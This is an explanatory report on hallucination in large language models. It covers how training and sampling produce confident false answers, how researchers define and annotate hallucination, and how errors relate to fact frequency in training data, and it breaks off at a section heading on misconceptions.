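# Hallucination in large language models: what it is, how training produces it, and whether a single response can be free of it

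## How a language model writes an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, and it then answers a question by adding one short piece of text after another. The answers are fluent and often right, but some are plausible, confident and false. Researchers call these hallucinations, though they disagree about exactly what the term covers.

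Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly a fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three are inventions, and Claude's does not fit the four letters. None of the chatbots declined to answer or asked for context. *Building pangenome graphs* (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024) describes a real PGGB, the PanGenome Graph Builder, which is software that aligns many genomes with one another and builds a graph of how they vary.

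### Tokens and the next-token distribution

A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens using a fixed list. The usual way to build the list, byte pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. A frequent word therefore ends up as one token and a rare word as several. The list for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models holds 201,088 tokens, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Some newer lists, such as the one described in the technical report *Motif 3* (2026), also contain tokens that span several words.

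A word can be split into tokens at awkward places. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the PGGB paper, gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which reaches the model as D/EEP/SEE/K. When asked how many Ds the name contains, DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten trials.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes what happens next. The network consists of several dozen layers, and each layer computes an internal state (a long list of numbers) for every position in the text. The state at one position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The network uses the final layer's state at the last position to compute a score for every token on its list. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, known as the next-token distribution. A separate, simple procedure called the sampler picks one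 token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The network then runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats until the sampler picks a token that marks the end.

Most systems let the developer adjust the randomness with a number called the temperature. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of picking that token is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

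At $T = 1$ the sampler uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most probable token more strongly, and near zero the sampler picks it almost every time.

A toy example with invented figures shows why this setting cannot fix a false answer. Suppose the text so far is "PGGB stands for" and only four tokens can come next. Of these, only "Pan" begins a correct expansion.

| Next token | Leads to | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T near 0 |
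|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poly | a false expansion | 32% | 40% | 56% | 100% |
| Perfect | a false expansion | 25% | 25% | 22% | 0% |
| Pan | PanGenome Graph Builder | 23% | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| Post | a false expansion | 20% | 15% | 8% | 0% |

The most likely continuation is false, so lowering the temperature makes the output more consistent and more often wrong. Raising it helps a little here, but only because this toy example has four tokens. With 200,000 tokens, a high temperature also makes nonsense more likely. Once the sampler picks "Poly", that token becomes part of the network's input and makes "nomial" a very likely next token, and no step in the procedure checks whether the finished phrase is true.

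### Pretraining

The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Pretraining for *Motif 3* used about 12.5 trillion tokens of text. The larger of OpenAI's two open models has 116.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. The training software runs the network over a stretch of text, reads the probability it gave to the token that came next, and slightly adjusts the parameters to raise that probability.

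The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability. If a genomics article continues with "Pan" and the model had given that token 0.20, the penalty is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. Had the model given it 0.90, the penalty would have been about 0.11. The average penalty over texts is the cross-entropy, and pretraining consists of making it small. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, write it as

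$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\sum_i \log \hat p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right]$$

Here $x$ is a text drawn from the source $p$ of the training data, $\hat p$ is the model, and the sum is over the tokens of $x$. The two forms are equal because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

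This formula has no term for truth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the 2025 paper, points out that no statement in the training text is labeled "true" or "false" and that the model gets only positive examples of fluent language. A false sentence in the training text counts the same as a true one. If the model gives probability to a sentence that is missing from the training text, whether true or false, the formula penalizes it only indirectly, because less probability is left for the text that is there.

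Labels would not remove every error either. OpenAI compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled pictures, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of pictures will let it work out a new animal's birthday from its face. Spelling and matching brackets are like telling cats from dogs, and large models rarely get them wrong, whereas giving an obscure date is like working out the birthday.

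This stage produces a base model. Given a question, the model continues the text in whatever way its training data make likely, which may be with an answer or another question.

### Post-training

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues with an assistant, using the same cross-entropy objective as before. In many systems, preference training comes next. Developers collect pairs of candidate answers, have people or another model choose the better one in each pair, and adjust the parameters to favour answers like the chosen ones.

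Reinforcement learning works on answers the model itself has written. A scoring rule gives each answer a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. For mathematics and other tasks with a checkable result, *RL-ARC* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models to report their confidence, gives the standard reward as 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. Correctness is now part of the objective, but the rule is crude because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0.

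How much a model learns about the world during post-training is debatable. According to Laubrock, an influential view holds that post-training adds little knowledge and mainly teaches format and style. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions, mostly on judging whether a person or an AI had written a given text. The results largely support that view for the models' internal representations of the text, but post-training could make their answers considerably better or worse. If this also holds for facts recalled from memory, which Laubrock did not test, post-training will seldom supply a fact that pretraining missed, but it can greatly change what the assistant does when the fact is missing.

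### Calibration and abstention

A model can be uncertain in a useful way. The standard comparison, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician A. P. Dawid, is with a weather forecaster. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability $t$, it rains on about a fraction $t$ of the days with that forecast. A forecaster can meet this standard without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is calibrated.

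A language model's forecast is less obvious, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, among questions where its confidence is 70%, its most common answer is right about 70% of the time. Across more than 650 evaluations, base models that answered immediately were nearly all well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to remove gaps between confidence and accuracy, because a model with 70% confidence on questions it gets right only 60% of the time could lower its cross-entropy by reducing that confidence. Kalai and colleagues prove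 a weaker form of this claim.

Post-training often brings back the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. To calculate calibration error, they sorted the probabilities that a model gave to the answer options into ten bands and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across the bands, so a perfect score is 0. Post-training, together with the chat format that assistants normally use, raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 (8B) from 62.8% to 69.1%, but also raised its calibration error from 0.066 to 0.167. For Gemma 3 (4B), accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58.1% and the error from 0.062 to 0.421. The error rose by an average of 0.158 over the six models. The kind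 of post-training seems to matter. In one family of models that Nakkiran and colleagues examined, the version with only supervised fine-tuning stayed fairly well calibrated, while the version that also had preference training was poorly calibrated.

A perfectly calibrated model can still give false answers. Unlike a forecaster, a chatbot usually gives an answer without stating its probability. If the model gives its most probable answer to every question on which it is 70% confident, about three in ten of those answers will be false.

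A model can instead abstain, which means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". Each response to a question with a single right answer is then correct, an error or an abstention. A model's coverage is the share of questions it answers instead of abstaining. Allowing a model to abstain does not always prevent errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

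### What counts as a single pass

A single-pass response is an answer the model writes straight through, with no reasoning text before it, no second sample, no lookup and no check afterwards. "Pass" refers to writing the text once, though the network still runs once for every token. Some writers call such a response "one-shot", which is easily confused with one-shot prompting, the unrelated practice of putting one worked example in the prompt. Nakkiran and colleagues put five examples in every prompt ("5-shot"), and each short answer they collected was still written in a single pass.

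A reasoning model writes intermediate text before its answer. The gpt-oss models have low, medium and high settings for how much of this text they write. The sampler produces the reasoning token by token, like the answer. Because the answer depends on all of the reasoning, the model can correctly answer some questions it would otherwise get wrong. For example, DeepSeek-R1 reliably counts the Ds in DEEPSEEK by first spelling out the name.

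Reasoning also changes what the model's probabilities mean. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced a model's reasoning with text that supported the opposite conclusion. The answer flipped, and the new answer's probability was still extremely close to 1. That probability measured how clearly the reasoning pointed to an answer and carried little information about whether the answer was true. Nakkiran and colleagues found that in mathematics, base models that were calibrated when answering immediately lost their calibration when they reasoned first.

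In repeated sampling, the model answers the same question several times, and a person or a program compares the results, perhaps keeping the majority answer or abstaining when the answers disagree. With search, the model issues a query and the system inserts the results into the text before the model continues. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a browsing tool partly to improve factuality and partly because the model's training data stop in June 2024.

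By this definition, the PGGB answers are not a clean example of a single pass, because DeepSeek ran with DeepThink, its reasoning mode, and the published methods don't make clear whether the other two chatbots reasoned or searched. The answers show that widely used assistants invented expansions of "PGGB" in late 2025, but they show very little about single passes.

The remaining questions are what should count as a hallucination, where hallucinations come from given the training described above, and whether an answer written in a single pass can be free of them. The last question is trivial unless the model must also answer a good share of what people ask, because a program that outputs "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood.

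## What counts as a hallucination

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "hallucination" to computer vision, where Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used it for something useful, adding plausible detail to low-resolution pictures with software. Later papers on image captioning and object detection used it for a mistake, such as naming an object that was not in the picture. In the late 2010s the word spread to machine translation, where it meant output with no connection to the source sentence. Summarization researchers soon used it for anything in a summary that the original document did not support.

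In all of these tasks, an evaluator could compare the output with an input. A chatbot often answers without a source document, and the word came to include false statements about the world. When Meta released its BlenderBot 2 chatbot in July 2021, it warned of hallucinations, meaning "confident statements that are not true". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes an even newer use of the word, for actions by AI agents that don't fit their instructions or surroundings.

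### Two summaries of one document

Whether a summary counts as a hallucination can depend on which definition is used. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a brochure that says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, although it actually opened in 1889. One model writes "The tower opened in 1899" (the copying summary). Another writes "The tower opened in 1889" without mentioning the brochure's mistake (the correcting summary).

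Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the document it summarizes. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document are allowed. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document. One article named Sadiq Khan as a likely candidate for mayor of London, and a system's summary called him a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material from elsewhere, even if it is true. Another system's summary of the same article correctly gave the year of the election as 2016, but this was an extrinsic hallucination because the article never gives the year.

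Under this definition, the summary that copies the brochure's year is not a hallucination, but the one that corrects it to 1889 is. Its type is less clear, since "1889" is new material but also misreports what the brochure says. Ji and colleagues instead define intrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict the source, and extrinsic ones as claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. By their definitions, the corrected summary is clearly intrinsic.

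Maynez and colleagues call correct information that is missing from the document a "factual hallucination" and consider it acceptable if it improves the summary. The summary that corrects the date seems to qualify. However, they also told their annotators that a summary that contradicts its document is not factual, so an annotator following the instructions would have had to mark the correct date as an error.

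By the time of ChatGPT a definition tied to a source document no longer covered most of what people complained about. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, therefore use two categories:

- **Factuality hallucination** is a conflict with real-world facts, or a claim that nobody can verify. Their examples are an answer crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone and one blaming the Eiffel Tower for the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed.
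- **Faithfulness hallucination** is a departure from the user's instructions, from the supplied text or from the answer's own logic. Examples are answering a question that the user wanted translated, and correctly reaching 2x = 8 but concluding that x = 3.

Both summaries count as hallucinations under this scheme, because the one that copies the brochure's date is factually wrong and the one that corrects it contradicts the brochure. A model could avoid both errors by leaving out the date, or by writing that the brochure gives 1899 but the tower opened in 1889.

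Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object that this mixes up two problems. They reserve "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data (extrinsic) or its input (intrinsic), and treat false claims about the world as a separate problem of factuality. If a model's training data end in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but not hallucinated. If a prompt includes a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true but hallucinated. By the same reasoning, the copying summary contains a factual error but no hallucination, and the correcting summary is an intrinsic hallucination.

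This definition needs no outside authority on what is true, but it is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues get around this by asking models about material in Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and about things that do not exist, such as a made-up Hong Kong bookstore. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, goes further and counts even a true statement as a hallucination if no training example supports it.

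Kalai and colleagues use the plainest definition, "plausible but false statements". By this definition, the copying summary is a hallucination and the correcting summary is not. The copying summary would not be a hallucination if it said "The brochure gives the opening year as 1899", because that is a true statement about the brochure.

Liu and colleagues try to fit all of these into one scheme. An evaluator must specify a reference world $W$ (what is true), a view function (which part of that world is relevant to the input and available to the model) and a conflict policy $P$ (which source wins when sources disagree). The evaluator then splits the output $y$ into its individual claims $C(y)$ and marks each one true, false or unknown. For an input $x$,

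$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \exists\, c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

where $T_{W,P}$ is the function that assigns the marks. A single false claim is enough, and an unknown one does not count. If the policy makes the brochure the only authority, the correcting summary hallucinates. If real-world facts override the brochure, the copying summary does.

| Definition | Copying summary (1899) | Correcting summary (1889) |
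|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues: unsupported by the document | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |
| Ji and colleagues: contradicts the source or cannot be verified from it | Not a hallucination | Intrinsic hallucination |
| Huang and colleagues: factuality or faithfulness | Factuality hallucination | Faithfulness hallucination |
| Bang and colleagues: inconsistent with training data or input | Factual error only | Intrinsic hallucination |
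| Kalai and colleagues: plausible but false | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| Liu and colleagues, brochure is the authority | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |
| Liu and colleagues, real-world facts override | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |

Liu and colleagues' scheme requires test builders to state a choice that other definitions leave implicit. This is useful because a claim that some method "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means little unless the reader knows which choice the test builders made. The scheme doesn't settle which summary is at fault, and Liu and colleagues don't claim it does.

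Kees van Deemter's *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024) criticises the classifications used for software that turns data into text, and proposes a synthesis based on logic. It treats hallucination together with omission, where the text leaves out something it should have conveyed. None of the definitions in the table covers omission, so a third summary that never mentions when the tower opened would not count as a hallucination under any of them, even if the date was the reason the user asked.

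From here on, "hallucination" means a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported. This definition covers both summaries. Factuality means agreement with the world, and faithfulness means agreement with the source or prompt.

### How far annotators agree

Maynez and colleagues tested whether people can apply their definition consistently. They took 500 BBC articles and five one-sentence summaries of each, four by neural networks of the time and one by the journalist. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries and marked the words that were intrinsic or extrinsic hallucinations. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.67 to 0.73, depending on who or what wrote the summaries.

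Annotators then used Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the hallucinated summaries were true, with a kappa between 0.88 and 0.91. They apparently agreed more easily on whether a summary was true than on whether the article supported it. The comparison is rough because one task had three labels and the other had two. The lower kappa also reflects disagreement about both whether a word is supported and which kind of hallucination it is.

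Inference from the document probably makes hallucination harder to judge. If an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President but never connects them, it is unclear whether a summary that says "President Obama" goes beyond the text. *FEQA* (2020), a paper on automatic tests of faithfulness, supports this with its finding that human raters agreed less about summaries that reworded the article heavily than about those that stayed close to its wording.

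In the study, all three annotators found a hallucination in 76.9% of the summaries written by journalists, about the same share as in the machine-written ones (73.1% to 79.3%). The journalists' "summaries" were the opening sentences of BBC articles, and they often contained facts that the rest of the article did not repeat. Careful and accurate writing can therefore have a high hallucination rate under this definition.

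In the machine-written summaries, hallucinations were usually errors. The best of the four systems hallucinated in 73.1% of its summaries, and only 7.8% of its summaries were both hallucinated and judged true by all three annotators. It was also the only system with pretraining, and it made the most true additions. Today's models have learned far more, so the 2020 proportions probably don't apply to them. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) gives true and false additions separate labels.

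A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how much an error matters, so a hallucination rate counts serious and minor errors equally. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) compares two mistakes in a summary of a medical consultation. Wrongly stating that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong treatment, while wrongly stating that the patient's wife was vomiting probably would not.

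Researchers are no more consistent than annotators. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. The survey is small, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

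### Types of error, and three meanings of "confabulation"

Kim and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer that the model gives without expressing doubt. To classify the error, they ask the same question again with different wording, instructions and sampler settings, but without adding hints. If the model answers any version correctly, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". If it gives a confident wrong answer to every version, they call the error a "confabulation". If it never answers correctly but admits uncertainty at least once, they don't count the error as a hallucination. The term "semantic illusion" comes from a puzzle in psychology. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they tend to answer "two", although they know that it was Noah.

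If a model answers a rephrased question correctly, it must have had the information in some usable form. Kim and colleagues tried 14 published methods on two models and found that those meant to correct hallucinations worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. Trying more rephrasings can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the number of confabulations is only an upper limit on what the model cannot retrieve. In practice, about ten rephrasings gave nearly the same labels as thirty.

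Other researchers use "confabulation" for an arbitrary invented answer that changes when someone asks the same question again, so repeated sampling can detect it. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai fit this definition. A false claim doesn't fit if the model learned it from its training text and repeats it every time, though it could be a confabulation under Kim and colleagues' definition. From here on, this report uses "confabulation" for the arbitrary, changing kind.

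Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, gives it yet another meaning, based on geometry. A sentence encoder is a program that converts a text into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar topics and wording end up close together. Marín uses these positions to define three types:

- **Unfaithfulness:** the answer lies closer to the question than to the document it should have drawn on.
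- **Confabulation:** the answer lies outside the region where sensible answers to the question fall, for example because it describes an invented mechanism.
- **Factual error within the frame:** the answer lies where a correct one would but is false, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia.

The scheme predicts which errors a detector can catch from the question and answer alone. To test it, Marín had a person with no expertise answer 212 questions in nine fields from memory and paired these wrong answers with correct ones. Marín then measured how often an encoder placed the correct answer closer to the question than the wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. On HaluEval, a popular benchmark with false answers written by ChatGPT, the rate was 88% to 97%, depending on the encoder, compared with 69% to 78% on the human answers.

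Detection performance also varied greatly by subject. It reached 87.8% in fields where a wrong explanation tends to borrow words from a neighbouring topic, such as explaining gene editing in terms of protein folding. It was 56.9%, not much above guessing, in fields whose answers follow a fixed template. Similarly, a single direction in the encoder's space that separates true answers from false ones carried over between subjects only where the false answers clearly differed in meaning from the true ones.

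Marín tested errors within the frame on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that pairs true answers with common misconceptions. Closeness to the question scored 0.365 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the false answers tended to be closer to the question than the true ones. This fits the prediction that such methods cannot catch a false answer that looks just like a true one.

Marín attributes the HaluEval gap to traces left in the text because ChatGPT was instructed to write falsehoods. This explanation is less convincing, because Marín also instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write false answers to the 212 questions, and detection on those was 73% to 76%, about the same as for the human answers. The gap may have more to do with HaluEval's particular questions and answers than with a model having been told to invent false ones. The human answers also all came from one English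 speaker.

### The dispute over the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a vivid perception without an outside stimulus, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for chatbot users. A model that continues text does not perceive anything, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that its errors are fundamentally different from human hallucinations. The computer scientist Mary Shaw also objects that the word treats software as a person and makes ordinary errors look like quirks.

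Some critics prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false stories that patients tell to fill gaps in memory, without meaning to deceive. Unlike "hallucination", it doesn't refer to perception, but it still describes a program in terms of a human disorder. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which about 40% of researchers favoured another term, "fabrication".

Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed the word "bullshit" instead of "hallucination" in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished a bullshitter, who does not care what is true, from a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. They argue that language models are indifferent to truth in this way, so a model's true statements are true only by accident. The label therefore applies to everything a model writes, not only to its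 errors.

This argument is partly right, since the pretraining objective has no term for truth. But "by accident" is an overstatement. Base models are often well calibrated on short factual answers, so their probabilities carry information about which answers are right, and reinforcement learning can reward correct answers directly. Even if the description were accurate, a word that covers both true and false output would not help count errors.

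The reasons for keeping the word "hallucination" are mostly practical. The newer sense is established enough that Merriam-Webster defined it in 2023 as "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm". Ji and colleagues defend the comparison because hallucinated text, like a hallucinated voice, is hard to tell from the real thing. Kim and colleagues keep the word as the general term because "confabulation", in its clinical sense, covers only errors that come from missing or inaccessible memories. Using "hallucination" does little harm as long as the writer defines it and nobody draws conclusions about machine perception from it.

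### Lies, outdated answers and fiction

To lie is to state something one believes to be false in order to deceive. None of the definitions above mentions belief or intent, so a hallucination need not be a lie. With semantic illusions, for example, a model may answer a question wrongly in one wording and correctly in another. Sensitivity to wording explains this without any intent to deceive, so the correct answer doesn't show that the model was hiding the truth the first time.

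Outdated answers are harder to classify. A model whose training data ended when Tokyo was the latest Olympic host may still name Tokyo after another city has hosted. That answer is a hallucination under the "plausible but false" definition, but not under Bang and colleagues' definition. Under Liu and colleagues' scheme, the classification depends on the date of the reference world. Counting these errors separately is useful because they need a different remedy, either newer data or a search.

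Whether a false statement in fiction counts as a hallucination depends on whether the model is asserting anything about the real world. A user who requests a detective story has not received a false claim just because the detective does not exist. Liu and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which the prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who evaluates summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while someone who tests general knowledge would accept it as true. Benchmarks such as HaluEval raise a related problem because they include false answers that a model wrote on request, which are closer to fiction than to errors.

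### How the definition decides whether elimination is possible

Some definitions make hallucination impossible to eliminate, for reasons that have little to do with what users experience. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that a model which gives every possible string a nonzero probability must hallucinate with some probability. Models that use softmax do this, because an exponential is never zero. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on the same framework, defines a model as hallucinating if it gives any probability to a hallucination. By that standard practically every language model hallucinates, even one that would produce a false sentence less than once in the lifetime of the universe.

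The same framework defines truth only in terms of the training documents. A fact is any statement that their source could produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that is not in Wikipedia. Such a model could avoid hallucination by repeating sentences it has seen, but it could not then draw new, correct conclusions from them.

Other definitions make hallucinations easy to eliminate, again for uninteresting reasons. If a hallucination is anything the source document does not support, a program can avoid hallucinating by copying the document's first sentence. Maynez and colleagues warn that such copying would score well on automatic tests of faithfulness. If a hallucination must be a confident error, a model can avoid hallucinating by beginning every answer with "I'm not sure, but maybe". Kim and colleagues would not count any of its wrong answers as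 hallucinations, but users would be no better able to tell them from the right ones.

Consistency with the training data is a more reasonable goal than truth about the world, which is harder to achieve. A model that recalled its training text perfectly, and abstained on everything else, would never hallucinate as Bang and colleagues define the term, but it would still repeat the text's mistakes and any facts that had since changed.

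Anyone who claims that hallucination is inevitable therefore needs to define the term. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, asserts that it is inevitable for every computable language model, whatever its design or training. The taxonomy includes ethical violations and faulty computer code as well as factual errors. A proof that a model must be wrong about some questions does not show that it must answer them. Whether it can avoid answering them in a single pass, while still answering a useful share of questions plainly, depends on how well it can distinguish answers it has learned from those it would have to invent.

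## Matching models' errors to the text they were trained on

Some models are public along with their training text, so researchers can search that text for the facts behind a set of questions and see which of its properties correlate with wrong answers. Because researchers don't change the text in these studies, they can identify correlations more easily than causes.

A model can repeat a falsehood that appears in its training text, such as a popular myth. It can also produce one that appears nowhere in the text, even if everything the text says on the subject is true. Filtering false text out of the training data can only help with repeated falsehoods.

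### Rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents relevant to each question. The models they tested included the BLOOM family, whose largest member has 176 billion parameters and whose training corpus includes 490 GB of English text. They searched the corpus with an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence.

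The largest BLOOM model answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents in its training text were relevant to the question, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Kandpal and colleagues found the same pattern with a second set of questions and in the GPT-Neo family, which was trained on a different corpus.

The document counts are rough. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the matching documents and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained related information, and the rest contained nothing useful. Random errors like these are more likely to obscure a trend than to create one.

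A more serious concern is that questions about obscure subjects may be inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues counter that human annotators were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But the annotators had the background text in front of them, so their results show that obscure facts are easy to find on a page and are little evidence of how hard those facts are to recall.

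Larger BLOOM models were more accurate on rare facts, but accuracy rose slowly with size. If the trend continued, a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents. This projection assumes that only size changes, and later models improved without getting larger.

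Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, made the counting more accurate by labelling the mentions of more than 7 million people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones. In an article about the quarterback Josh Allen, for example, "the team" counts as a mention of the Buffalo Bills. An ordinary search for the name would miss it, and a search for "Buffalo" would also return pages about the city. As they retrieved more results, the share of correct results fell as low as 27% for name searches but stayed above 97% for searches using their labels.

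They trained small models on this corpus and compared them with existing open models on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects that range from famous to obscure:

| Model | Correct, all questions | Correct, subject and answer often appear together |
|---|---|---|
| LMEnt (up to 1B parameters) | 7.4% | 66% |
| Pythia (1.4B) | 8.7% | 67% |
| OLMo (1B) | 10.4% | 66% |
| OLMo-2 (1B) | 13.9% | 74% |

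All four did far worse on the full set, which contains many obscure subjects. OLMo-2 answered a third more questions than OLMo at about the same size, so how developers train a model also matters. The wording of the text matters as well as how often a fact appears in it. Gottesman and colleagues found that their models learned a fact better when the text named the entities outright.

Models with a billion parameters are very small by 2026 standards. Outside researchers can't repeat the count for most leading models, because the models' developers don't publish the training text.

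### Words that often appear together

When a model gets a fact wrong, the words that appear near the subject in its training text may influence which wrong answer it gives. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-Neo models and the related GPT-J to complete sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". The models' training corpus, the Pile, is public, so Kang and Choi could count how many of its documents contained both the subject and each possible answer. GPT-J gave Google as the owner of Bell Labs. Bell Labs appears with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia, the correct answer, in 1,744.

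A program that always picked the answer that appeared with the subject in the most documents got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J, when both had to choose among answers of the right type. A model can therefore score well on such a test with little more than word associations. This doesn't show that GPT-J does the same thing internally, since the two could be right about different facts.

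In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more training documents than the correct answer did. This pattern does not explain the other 62%.

The share was 95% for the facts whose correct answers appeared least often with the subject, and 0% for those whose answers appeared in every document about it. Kang and Choi conclude that the bias is worse for rare facts, but part of the rise is arithmetic, because almost any word can appear in more documents than an answer found in 1% of them, and no word can appear in more than an answer found in all of them.

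The wrong answers provide better evidence. Even for the rarest facts, GPT-J's wrong answer appeared in an average of 26% of the documents about the subject, far more than most words would. But many wrong answers were names like London and Tokyo, so the result may reflect how common those names are in all kinds of text rather than any special link to the subject. Two words can also appear in the same long document without being related.

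In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a related error in which one part of a question causes a model to overlook another. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered "Kim Jong Un". This can happen even if the training text never claims that Kim sings, because a great deal of true text links him to North Korea. They compared OLMo's errors with its public training corpus, Dolma, and found that more frequent facts tended to displace less frequent ones. They also produced such errors in models they had trained only on true statements.

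Current models still make errors that look like this. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions that each describe a scientist and offer two names. Most of the description fits both people, but one added fact rules out one of them. Their example is a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", and the two names are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may pick Einstein because the theory's name is so strongly associated with him.

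With web search turned off, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families. In many cases the model answered correctly when Hu and colleagues asked about the relevant facts separately, so a missing fact did not cause the error.

A second test had 500 everyday choices in which the tempting option cannot work, such as walking to a car wash. Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to associations that are frequent in the training text, but they did not count anything in that text. They chose the tempting associations for the everyday questions from a database of word associations collected from people.

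### Widespread misconceptions

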